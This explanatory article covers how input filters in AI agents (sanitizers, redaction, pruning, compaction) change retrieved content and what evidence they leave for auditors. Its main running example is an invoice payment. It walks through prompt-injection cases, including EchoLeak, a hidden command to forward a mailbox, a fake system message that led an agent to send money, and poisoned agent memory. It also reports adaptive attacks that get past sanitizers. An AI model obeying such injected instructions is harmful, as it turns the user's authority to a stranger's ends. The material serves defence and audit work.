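# Preserving retrieved evidence for audit when an AI agent's inputs are filtered

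## From a retrieved page to an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It may search the web, open files, read email, run code or make payments, and after each step the model decides what to do next. Much of what it reads comes from outside sources, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs. This material is called retrieved content, and strangers wrote much of it.

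Retrieved content often passes through a filter, meaning any step that changes the content before the model reads it. Filters remove hostile instructions, hide passwords, cut irrelevant passages and shorten long histories. They protect the agent and the people who rely on it. They also make it harder to explain later what the agent did, because the model read a different text from the one retrieved, and the operator may have kept only one of them, or neither.

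### The path from source to action

A language model only turns text into more text. The code around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the term for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. This code runs the tools, formats their output, assembles the next prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes the agent's memory.

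*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final answer.

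In this loop, an email stays on a mail server until the model outputs a request for it and the harness fetches it. At that point the harness holds the original copy, which is the content exactly as it arrived. A filter then changes the content to produce the filtered copy. The harness places the filtered copy in the model input, which is the complete text sent to the model for one call. This text also includes the standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever remains of the earlier steps. The model processes the input and outputs a request for an action, such as a payment, and the harness carries out the action.

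The email looks the same in the filtered copy and the model input during a short task, but may not during a long one. Anthropic's *Context editing*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a service that replaces old tool results with placeholder text once a prompt passes a set length, by default 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The service leaves the three most recent tool results alone. Anthropic's servers make the change just before the prompt reaches the model, while the customer's program keeps the full history. A customer who later opens that history may therefore find an email that was missing from the model input when the agent decided to pay.

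Retrieved content can also reach an agent's decision through the memory that some agents keep between sessions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it to memory, and recalled them later on other websites. The action and its source are then in different sessions, so a log of either session alone will not connect them.

A trace is the recorded sequence of a run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats provenance as the more demanding of the two, because a trace lets somebody inspect the pieces of a run, while provenance also records how those pieces relate.

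### Why anyone filters, and how

The main security reason for filtering an agent's inputs is prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so an outsider can insert a command into something the agent will read. For example, a web page might contain a command, invisible to human visitors, to forward the user's mailbox to a certain address. An agent that obeys is using the user's authority to follow someone else's instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

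Sanitizing is filtering that addresses this threat by removing or rewriting text that may carry hostile instructions. The sanitizer in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), for example, removes suspect sentences and rejoins the rest in their original order.

Redaction removes or masks sensitive data, such as names, account numbers or passwords, so that it does not reach the model, the company that runs it, or later steps of the task. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, replaces a secret access key with a label that marks the redaction.

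Pruning drops passages that seem irrelevant. It saves space and can improve answers by reducing "context rot", which a guide from Anthropic describes as the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as their context grows.

When an agent's context window (the most text its model can handle in one call) fills up, compaction replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary. In Anthropic's illustration, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand, and the agent continues from the summary as if it were the original history.

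Filtering can change what the system logs as well as what the model reads. The defence in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, can scan tool outputs for secrets and rewrite them before the system stores them. An operator who uses that setting has no copy of the original output.

A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, partly solves this problem. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one digit of an account number gives a different one. An auditor cannot read an email's text from its hash, but if someone later produces an email and claims that the agent received it, the auditor can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one on file. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to agents, includes a record of every document that its sanitizer changed, with the hash and length of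 the original and sanitized versions and the rule that made the change. Shah and Kathrotia propose a similar record for working agents, with hashes in the log, the full text in a separate store, and each log entry chained to the one before it so that auditors can detect tampering.

### The supplier's invoice

A company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a message, apparently from the supplier, saying that its bank account has changed and giving the new number. The filter replaces that sentence, including the number, with a placeholder. The agent reads the rest of the message, finds no other account, and pays the old one on file.

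Companies are already trying out agents of this kind. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports that BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a live pilot in October 2026 in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), in *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, describes the fraud as a scam on people who transfer funds, in which criminals often take over a legitimate business email account to bring about an unauthorised transfer. IC3 puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to losses from investment fraud. According to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), the FBI recognises at least six types of this fraud, including a supplier's request to pay an invoice into a different bank account.

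*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a sanitizer that looks for claims that a payee's account has changed and replaces each claim, including the new account it gives, with a placeholder. When the researchers ran their system without a sanitizer, a model that reviewed refused actions approved a transfer to the attacker's account, though the user had only asked the agent to pay a bill.

But suppliers do change banks, and some of these notices are genuine. The example can go either way:

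| | The email is a fraud | The notice is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Original copy | Gives a criminal's account number | Gives the supplier's new account number |
| Filtered copy | Placeholder | Placeholder |
| Model input | Request, invoice, email with placeholder | Request, invoice, email with placeholder |
| Action | Agent pays the old account | Agent pays the old account |
| Result | The filter has blocked a theft | The filter has lost a true notice, and the money goes to an account the supplier no longer uses |

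The three middle rows are the same in both columns. Someone who has only the filtered copy, the model input and the payment record cannot tell which column applies, however carefully the operator logged all three. Test results are also little help in estimating how often the right-hand column occurs. Lim and colleagues ran their system on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, and the payee rule matched no text in the benchmark's own data. Their scores therefore do not measure how many genuine notices the rule would delete in a real accounts department.

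The original copy gives a person details to check, but it does not by itself show whether a claim is true. A competent forger can write an email that reads word for word like a genuine one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the general point in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent with no outside means of checking cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one, and that a defender who rejects all such claims will also block the true ones. The sentence about the bank account contains no command, only a factual claim that may be true or false. With the new account number and the sender's address, a person can call the supplier on a known number and find out. With only the placeholder, they can still call, but they cannot read out the account number for the supplier to confirm.

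(The sanitizer that Lim and colleagues built does keep the text it removes, as evidence for its own later checks. The example assumes a filter that keeps nothing, since that is the case in which the trouble shows most plainly.)

### Who will read the record

At least three kinds of reader may later open the record of this payment, and they would not ask it for the same things.

A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own rules. Suppose the company has adopted IC3's advice to verify any change of account details through a second channel. The auditor will ask whether a request for a change arrived and from what address, what the filter did to it and under which rule, and whether anyone then contacted the supplier. More generally, Shah and Kathrotia list three properties that an auditor has to establish: where content came from, whether it survived a rewrite,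 and, if the harness has undone any steps, whether the recovery was complete. If the log holds only the email's source and the filtered copy, the auditor can tell from the placeholder that the filter removed something, but not whether the company's own rule required somebody to act on the missing sentence.

An investigator may be called in because the supplier says it hasn't been paid, or because the police are tracing a fraud. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including filters. Without these records, an investigator can't see what each component contributed. Anyone who wants to re-run the incident also needs the complete model input. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories on EchoLeak describe what happened but omit the details that would show how and why the assistant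 complied. To learn that, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. A fraud investigator may want much simpler evidence. IC3 tells victims to keep original emails and supply any bank accounts the criminals used, but in the invoice example the filter removed the bank account.

The remaining reader is a faithfulness checker, which may be a person or another program. A faithfulness check tests whether the evidence an agent received supports its output, or whether the output was actually based on that evidence. Suppose the agent reports, "I paid the account on file. The supplier's email gave no other account." This report is accurate when checked against the filtered copy but false when checked against the original, though the agent had no way of knowing that. Wang and colleagues separate evidence that supports a conclusion from steps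 in the run that influenced it, and they note that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the invoice example, the deleted sentence might have justified a different payment, but the model never read it. The placeholder may well have affected what the model did, though it doesn't justify any decision.

People who build and oversee agents have answered these demands in three ways. Some think the operator should keep both the original and the filtered copy so that a later reader can compare them. Others think the operator should keep as little content as possible, because a store of unfiltered emails is a risk to the people who appear in them. A third group thinks the filter should mark suspect text as untrusted instead of deleting it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does something similar when it wraps retrieved text in tags that name its source before a second model reviews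 the agent's actions.

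## How filters change retrieved text and what they leave behind

The placeholder in the invoice example shows a reader that text is missing and where it was. Many filters remove text without leaving a marker, so the model receives smooth prose with no sign that anything is gone. How much a later reader can learn depends on how the filter works, which varies a good deal even among filters built for the same purpose.

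### Sanitizers that rewrite the text

One way to sanitize a document is to have a language model reproduce it without the hostile parts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, DataFilter, trained to do this. It receives the user's request and the retrieved data, and outputs the data without any injected instructions. It needs the request because ordinary text is full of harmless commands, such as the items on a to-do list. An early version that never saw the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by discarding every sentence that looked like an instruction.

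The researchers built their training set from about 19,000 public examples, each pairing an instruction with some data. They planted the instruction from one example at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle of another example's data, and trained the model to output the original data. If *u* is the user's request, *x* the data with the planted instruction and *x\** the clean data, training minimises −log *p*(*x\** | *u*, *x*), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the exact clean text. The training set also included every example with nothing planted, so that the model would learn to copy clean data without deleting anything.

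After deleting an injected instruction, early versions of the model sometimes made up a continuation instead of copying the rest of the document, which matters a great deal to an auditor. The deletion seems to have triggered the model's learned tendency to continue text plausibly. To correct this, Wang and colleagues cut off the end of the clean data in some training examples before inserting the instruction, and removed the clean data entirely in others, so that the correct output was text that stopped abruptly or no text at all. This training discourages invention but doesn't rule it out, because the model writes out the whole email again and can add a sentence as it does so, unlike a program that can only delete text.

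DataFilter outputs only the cleaned text, without listing its deletions or marking where they were. A reader can find every change by comparing the output with the original email, but can't tell from the output alone whether DataFilter changed the email at all.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-output firewall that also rewrites text but needs no training. The harness sends each tool output to a general-purpose model, along with the user's task and a prompt to remove any injected instruction unrelated to that task. The model returns a short explanation of what it removed and why, a true-or-false flag for whether the original was safe, and the cleaned output, which is the only field the agent receives.

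An operator who saved the other two fields would have a log of the filter's decisions with almost no extra effort. The log would be imperfect because the explanation is only a model's description of the deleted text. An explanation such as "Removed a request to change payment details" might be accurate but omit the account number. An investigator could still use the log to work out which emails to look for on the mail server.

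### Sanitizers that only delete

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that an injected instruction works by getting a model to obey it. The method gives a small model the retrieved text and tells it to do whatever the text says, but stops generation after one token, so the model never carries out the instruction. The program then looks at the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each input token influenced that output token. Tokens that belong to an instruction should have unusually high weights.

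A model has many layers, each with many sets of attention weights called heads. For each input token *k*, PISanitizer averages the weights across the heads of a layer and keeps the highest average from any layer:

*s*ₖ = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*)

Here *H* is the number of heads in a layer, and *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight that token *k* receives from head *h* in layer *l*. The program smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks and merges those that are close together, since the words of an instruction are usually next to each other. If the score of the highest-scoring group exceeds a threshold, the program deletes that group. It then repeats the process up to five times, in case the attacker planted several instructions.

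Geng and colleagues measured the deletions token by token, which few other teams do. On texts containing attacks, the method deleted 90% of the injected tokens and left the rest in place. On average, 20% of the tokens it deleted from these texts were legitimate. On clean texts thousands of tokens long, it deleted less than one token on average, though even a single token can be part of an account number.

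SONAR, the sentence-removing method from *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, uses a natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or neither. SONAR compares each retrieved sentence with the user's instruction in both directions. A sentence gets a high suspicion score if it contradicts the instruction more than the other sentences in the same document do. SONAR marks a sentence as a "seed" if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average or if it reads like a command.

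The program then adds sentences neighbouring the seeds that also fit the instruction poorly. It deletes everything from the first of these sentences to the last, including any harmless sentences in between. It also deletes nearby sentences closely related in meaning to a seed. It leaves no marker where it deleted text.

If no sentence qualifies as a seed, SONAR picks the most suspicious one anyway, so it removes at least one sentence from every text that has more than one, even when there is no attack. On clean inputs, this cut about four percentage points from the share of tasks that the tested models handled properly. The developers consider that a small loss, and for summarising a web page it probably is. But a company that ran SONAR over a thousand harmless emails, each several sentences long, would lose at least a thousand sentences, and the filtered copies would not show where they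 had been.

### Two sanitizers that guard actions

The key step in the invoice example is a payment. Two recent systems give steps like this extra scrutiny, but they handle the removed text in opposite ways.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, leave retrieved text alone until the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending money. The system then estimates what is driving the proposal by leaving out parts of the model input one at a time. For a proposed action *Y*, a model input *C* and some part *X* of that input, the influence of *X* is

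Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

Suppose the probability that an agent makes a certain transfer is 0.5 with the full context, 0.45 without the user's request and 0.005 without a particular email. Measured as the drop in the natural log of the probability, the request's influence is about 0.1 and the email's is about 4.6, so the email is the main reason for the transfer. A smaller stand-in model calculates these probabilities because many commercial models don't make theirs available. By default, the system sanitizes any tool output that influences the action more than the user's request does.

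To sanitize retrieved text, CausalArmor prompts a language model to return only the cleaned text, without any explanation, and replaces the original with it. It then overwrites the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder and has the agent choose its action again.

One test case shows why the researchers also overwrote the agent's earlier reasoning. A user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The file announced a rent increase, but it also contained a fake system message telling the agent to send money to unlock the full document. The sanitizer removed the fake message, but the agent sent the money anyway because its earlier reasoning still included that instruction. When the system also overwrote that reasoning, the agent went back to dealing with the rent. Across all the tests, overwriting reduced average attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%.

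Events are harder to reconstruct from the cleaned history because it contains neither the attack nor the reasoning it produced. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may make the system harder to debug, and they recommend logging and access controls. The influence scores would be especially worth logging because they point to the document behind the suspicious proposal, and few audit logs contain such direct evidence.

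SPILLWAY, the system with the rule about changed bank accounts, keeps more of the text it removes. Its sanitizer uses fixed rules and no language model. Besides claims about changed accounts, the rules replace passages that follow the format of a known attack template and passages that address the agent about its task. A separate rule handles forged chat messages. Lim and colleagues use the retained passages to limit a later review step. When the system refuses an action, a second model may review the refusal, unless it involves a recipient or account that appears in the removed text.

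SPILLWAY also builds an index of people, addresses and accounts from the raw tool returns, before the sanitizer changes them. A value enters the index only if a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender field of an email, so an account number written in the body of a message is left out. In the invoice example, the sender's address would be in the index and the new account number would be among the removed passages. Lim and colleagues designed both stores for use while the agent is running, so an operator who wants them months later has to arrange to save them.

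### How much useful text the sanitizers lose

All these systems do well against the attacks researchers usually test. The table gives results for four of the systems. Attack success is the highest rate among the attacks in each test, and the last column shows performance on ordinary work without an attack.

| Sanitizer | Test and model | Attack success, without and with the filter | Ordinary work, without and with the filter |
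|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 42.5%, 1.2% | 81.4%, 79.4% |
| Tool-output firewall | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 57.7%, 0.0% | 83.0%, 74.1% |
| PISanitizer | HotpotQA (questions over several documents), Llama 3.1 8B | 96%, 4% | 0.59, 0.59 |
| CausalArmor | AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the models and attacks differ. With SPILLWAY, no attacks using AgentDojo's standard template succeeded on any of three models. With SONAR, the attack success rate stayed below 2% in its main ablation tests but reached 15% on a set of coding tasks.

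The last column is only a rough guide to how much legitimate text a filter deletes, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the filter or succeed after losing a sentence that the task didn't need. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that their firewall seemed to have spoiled, and attributed two to deleted text and seven to the agent's own mistakes. Yet they also report that the firewall never mistook a harmless response for an attack. The two findings can't describe the same runs, since those two tasks failed with no attack present. Their figures for ordinary work with the firewall also differ, from 74.1% in the main results to 67.7% in the detailed results for the same benchmark.

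Filters can have much more trouble with longer documents. Geng and colleagues tested DataFilter on texts of thousands of words, including a task in which a model must say which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs matches a summary. With no attack present, the model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.33 when the filter was used. DataFilter competes with their own method, and its developers intended it for shorter material. Still, a drop that large is hard to explain unless the filter was losing or garbling whole paragraphs. This matters because agents do read long reports and contracts.

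Attackers who adapt to a filter also succeed far more often than the table suggests. DataFilter let through 83% of attacks that another language model had refined against it, and the firewall let through 30% in a three-stage test that ended with such attacks. Other defences did worse in both tests. Missed attacks are easier to investigate than wrongful deletions because they remain in the filtered copy. Deleting a genuine notice also removes the evidence of the mistake from that copy. An operator who reviews only filtered copies will therefore find misses but no wrongful deletions, and may conclude that the filter is too lenient.

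### Redaction

Redaction has two stages, finding the sensitive data and replacing it. For data with a fixed shape, the program searches for a pattern and may then run an arithmetic check. An international bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits. After a standard procedure that reorders the characters and converts letters to digits, a valid number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A random string of the right shape passes about one time in 97, so the check removes most false alarms. Names and street addresses have no such structure, so the program uses a model trained to label words based on context, such as whether "Chase" is a bank, a person or a verb.

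The program can miss a sensitive item or mask something harmless, such as an eight-digit order number that looks like a British bank account number. If a detector finds 99% of sensitive items and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of missing at least one in a file that contains 20. Lowering the detection threshold catches more sensitive items but also masks more harmless text.

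Masking too much can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a second firewall, which removes unnecessary personal information from whatever the agent sends to a tool. Attack success fell from 57.7% to 18.2%, since many of the attacks were attempts to steal data. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.0% to 70.0%, which the researchers attribute to the removal of details that the tools needed. These figures measure task completion, not the proportion of items wrongly masked. The researchers prompt the model in their other firewall, which cleans tool outputs, to leave personal information alone. An operator who wants to both clean retrieved content and mask personal information in it therefore needs two filters and a separate record for each.

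How a filter replaces sensitive text matters as much as how it detects it. The simplest replacement is a fixed label such as "[ACCOUNT]", from which nobody can recover the original number. ClawGuard uses this type of label for secret keys. A fixed label also hides whether two numbers are the same. If an invoice gives the supplier's old account and an email gives a new one, both become "[ACCOUNT]", and the model can't tell that they differ.

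Numbered labels avoid that problem. The program writes "[ACCOUNT_1]" for the first number and "[ACCOUNT_2]" for the second, and uses the same label each time a number recurs. The agent can see that the email gives a different account from the one on file, and can alert a person without reading either number. If the program also stores a table linking labels to numbers, the labels become reversible tokens, and an authorised investigator can look up the originals. Somebody then has to protect the table, because it contains the sensitive numbers.

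### Pruning

A pruning program usually divides the retrieved text into passages or sentences, scores each for relevance to the current question, and keeps either those above a threshold or as many of the highest-scoring ones as will fit. Some prompt compressors instead use a small language model to find and delete individual words that are easy to predict from their surroundings, on the assumption that the main model doesn't need them. The amount of compression is usually reported as the compression ratio, which is the original length divided by the length kept. Cutting 10,000 tokens to 2,000 is fivefold compression and discards 80% of the tokens.

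A pruner may work perfectly and still delete text that an auditor needs. If the agent is asking how much it owes a supplier, a good pruner will drop a sentence about the supplier changing banks because it is irrelevant to that question. The sentence becomes important one step later, when the agent asks where to send the money. Because no attacker is involved, a log of security events would not record the deletion.

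Word-level compression can also remove the words needed to interpret exact data. The compressor might drop the short word "not", or a name that is easy to predict because it has already appeared three times. It would tend to keep an account number, which is hard to predict, but might drop the words that identify it as the old or new account.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness can keep the model input short without pruning, by storing a long document as a file and giving the model a tool for reading parts of it. The model opens what it needs and can go back for more. This is much better for an auditor than deletion, because the whole document remains available, at least while the task lasts, and the tool calls record which parts the model opened and when. An investigator can see from these calls, but not from a pruned copy,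 that an agent never opened the page with the new bank details.

### Compaction

Compaction starts when the agent's history reaches a set length. The harness has a model summarize the goal, the decisions made, the unfinished steps and any facts that later steps will need. The harness then starts a new model input with the standing instructions and the summary, sometimes adding the last few messages in full. If the history reaches the limit again, the harness repeats the process, and the earlier summary is part of what the model summarizes.

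Errors accumulate in this chain. If each round kept 90% of the remaining details, about 35% of the original ones would be left after ten rounds. The true rate depends on the model and the task, and important details should survive longer than trivial ones. Once a summary omits a detail, the next one can't include it unless the agent goes back to the source or the model fills it in without evidence.

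Operators have a strong incentive to compact often, because text gets more expensive to generate as the model's input grows. For three open-weight models, Belcak and colleagues estimate that each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much when the server allows 256,000 tokens of context as when it allows 16,000. They compared keeping the full history with two compaction schedules, the more extreme of which allows the agent at most one action between summaries. Across a broad range of tasks, frequent compaction reduced the strongest models' accuracy little or not at all. Even at one action per summary, performance on long programming tasks did not collapse.

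This is good news for anyone who pays for agents and will probably make compaction more common, but we learn less from it about how well the summaries serve as evidence. One of the benchmarks in the comparison has 500 real software problems, and an agent passes if its repair passes a hidden set of tests. The tests don't check whether the summary recorded which file led to the repair or whose comment the agent relied on, so a summary can contain everything needed to finish a job and almost nothing about how the agent reached its decisions.

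Compaction can also remove constraints that users set. In the ConPACT tests, compactors kept on average just 17% of them. For the invoice agent, a constraint might be "never pay a new account until someone has phoned the supplier". If the summary omits that line, the agent may break the rule without the rule having appeared in any of its model calls. An auditor needs both the user's original message and the summary to trace the fault to the compaction step, because with the message alone, the agent will appear to have disobeyed. Summaries can also include entries that nothing in the history supports, and fail to preserve who said what.

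### Many originals, one filtered copy

All four kinds of filter share a limit that better analysis can't overcome. Write *f* for the filter and *f*(*x*) for the filtered copy of an original *x*. Suppose two different originals, *x* and *y*, give the same filtered copy:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), although *x* ≠ *y*

If a filter *f* produces the same text from two different originals, *x* and *y*, no analysis of the filtered copy can tell which original it came from. This is true of any analysis *g*, whether by a forensic laboratory, a fraud detector or a far more capable model, because *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) implies *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*)). Passing the text through another filter doesn't help, since that filter also receives the same input in both cases.

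In the invoice example, *x* is the fraudulent email and *y* the genuine notice, and both end up with the same placeholder. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact. If *z* is the filtered copy, then

*P*(*x* | *z*) / *P*(*y* | *z*) = [*P*(*x*) / *P*(*y*)] × [*P*(*z* | *x*) / *P*(*z* | *y*)]

Both originals are certain to produce *z*, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. If a quarter of such notices at this company are frauds, an investigator without outside evidence should still put the chance of fraud at a quarter, however long they study the filtered copy.

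Compaction can turn many different histories into the same summary. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and compacts a history of 100,000 tokens into a summary of at most 3,000, there are far more possible histories than possible summaries, so some histories must share one. At least one summary must be shared by so many histories that their count is 485,000 digits long. Nearly all of those histories would be gibberish, but the sensible ones also far outnumber the possible summaries.

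Extra records can help distinguish the originals. The name of the rule that fired doesn't help here, because the same rule fired in both cases. Content hashes of *x* and *y* differ, but a hash is useful only once somebody produces the email. If the filter only deletes text, the operator can rebuild the original exactly from the removed text and its position. A filter that rewrites text requires keeping the original itself or a complete list of differences.

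Keeping only the original may not show what the model read. DataFilter's output depends on the user's request as well as the email, and CausalArmor's also depends on the action the agent had proposed. Reproducing the filtered copy requires those inputs and the same version of the filter. Even that may not be enough when a language model does the filtering. In their DataFilter tests, Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's results varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A rule-based sanitizer like SPILLWAY's should give the same output each time.

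The last column of this table describes each design as published, before an operator adds any logging.

| Filter | What is lost | Record that remains by default |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Suspected instructions, sometimes legitimate text, and any certainty that the wording is original | Cleaned text only |
| Tool-output firewall | Suspected instructions, sometimes details that the task needs | Cleaned text, plus a short explanation and a safety flag that the harness can save |
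| PISanitizer | Tokens that a model treats as instructions, and some of their neighbours | Cleaned text only |
| SONAR | At least one sentence from any text with several | Remaining sentences, with no marks at the gaps |
| CausalArmor | Suspected instructions and the agent's later reasoning | Cleaned text, and a placeholder for the reasoning |
| SPILLWAY | Text that matches fixed rules, including claims of a changed account | Placeholders, the removed passages and an index from the raw tool returns, all held for use during the run |
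| Redaction with a fixed label | The sensitive value, and whether two values were the same | The label, which shows the type of data and its position |
| Redaction with reversible tokens | Nothing, for someone with access to the table | Numbered labels and a separate table of values |
| Pruning | Passages or words that seemed irrelevant to the question at the time | The passages kept |
| Compaction | Most of the wording of the history, and often its sources and conditions | The summary, sometimes with the latest messages |

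## The case for storing both the original and the filtered text

An operator can avoid most of the losses in that table by saving retrieved content before any filter runs and the complete model input for every call. Supporters of this approach argue that neither text can replace the other, because the original shows what outside sources returned, the model input shows what the agent could act on, and comparing the two shows what the filters did.

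Suppose the invoice agent has paid the wrong account. The correct number may never have been in the mailbox, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have received it but not used it. An investigator who has only the filtered text can't tell whether a missing number was removed or was never there, and one who has only the original can't tell whether the filter removed the number or the model failed to use it. Comparing the two lets the investigator identify the cause and decide whether to question the supplier, repair the filter or change the model.

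Keeping both texts also lets the operator measure how often a filter deletes text it should have kept, which is impossible from filtered copies alone. Staff can draw a random sample of deleted passages and check each one with the supplier. If 1% of the deletions were genuine notices, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Finding no genuine notices in a sample that size is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

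Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes a similar argument about agents' memory. One program should append everything to a source record that nobody edits, and another should derive the agent's working notes from it. The operator can then rebuild badly designed notes from the source record, whereas nobody could restore what a program removed by rewriting the record in place.

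### Why some practitioners would keep only the model input

tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, an essay for engineers, starts from a customer who complains about a refund that an agent issued six days earlier. Since then staff have edited the prompt four times, switched models and rebuilt the search index. The harness had also trimmed the conversation to fit a smaller context window. Feeding the full transcript to the model won't reproduce the refund, because the model never read the full transcript.

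The essay therefore recommends saving the text sent to the model byte for byte, with every cut and summary already applied. "The wire form is the only form that replays," it argues, and an operator who can keep only one version should keep that one. To replay a call properly, the operator also needs the exact model version, the tool definitions and the settings that control randomness. (The essay's full list includes every tool result as well, so it ranks the model input above the original without dismissing the original.)

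This is sensible advice for someone who has to choose, but the model doesn't always receive the same text that the operator's program sends. The context-editing service described earlier edits the text on Anthropic's servers, and the response includes only totals, such as eight tool results and 50,000 tokens cleared. Since the service clears the oldest results first, an operator can usually infer which ones were cleared, but never holds a copy of the edited input.

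Other services return an item that the operator can store but not read. When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, they send back an encrypted item for the program to include in later calls. The documentation calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The compaction service described in xAI's *Advanced API Usage* also returns an encrypted item. An operator could save such an item and send it to the model again without finding out whether the summary mentioned the supplier's new account. The history from before the compaction would be the only version a person could read.

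### What replay can test

Replay means running an agent again from a record of an earlier run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output at each of the agent's "boundaries", the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a "cut-point" replay, the developer picks some boundaries to run live with new code, while the rest return their saved outputs.

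Holding the recorded model output fixed works well for testing a repair. Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, including a payment in which an attacker substitutes the account. In that replay, their test fails when the payment tool has no account check and passes once a developer adds one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a similar recorder for multi-agent systems, which also saves the dependencies between steps and the settings needed to restart the system.

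Asking the model to decide again is less exact. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026, not the Shah who co-wrote the audit design below) traces the variation in hosted models' answers to rounding errors, which depend on how the server groups its requests. The system therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a "black-box recorder" for agents, treats a second run as a new experiment, not a reproduction.

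Causal Agent Replay uses this variation. It takes the exact state from which the agent made a decision, has the model decide again many times, and measures how often the bad outcome still follows. The agent committed to that outcome at the last step where deciding again still makes a clear difference. If a hidden instruction leads an agent to issue a refund, this is usually the step before the refund call, where the agent decided to make it.

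However, none of these methods can reveal a filter's mistake if the recording starts after the filter. An investigator could replay the invoice agent repeatedly from its model input and learn only that it made a reasonable decision given the filtered text.

Chronicle has this gap in two places. It removes secrets before saving anything, so a replay can't recover them. It also saves a boundary's inputs and outputs, but not the steps between them. If a sanitizer runs inside the email tool, the record will contain only the filtered email. A developer could fix this by marking the sanitizer as its own boundary, which would save the text before and after filtering.

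An operator who has the original can use replay to test the filter. Causal Agent Replay includes an operation that replaces a tool result and lets the agent continue from there. To measure the effect of the deletion, an investigator could replace the filtered email with the original, disconnect the real payment system and run the agent fifty times. If the agent tried to pay the new account in 45 of those runs, the deletion very likely changed the outcome. If it stopped and asked a person every time, the deletion had a different effect.

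### Harnesses that already keep the original

Some harnesses store originals for reasons unrelated to auditing. They keep a full history and derive a shorter text from it for each model call. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* calls the shorter text a "compiled view", comparing it to a program compiled from source code. Developers can improve the view without changing the full history.

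*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that adds each message, tool call and result to a log it never edits, so the original messages remain there after a stretch of the conversation is compacted. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) also describes an append-only log, with a separate entry listing what each round of compaction removed. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), the model selects what to collapse into a summary and can fetch any of the originals by its old label.

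*SoL-Pi* (2026) applies the idea to individual tool outputs. The harness archives the exact output and has a cheaper model extract the important evidence into a short "receipt" for the main agent. If an automatic check of the receipt fails, the agent gets the original instead.

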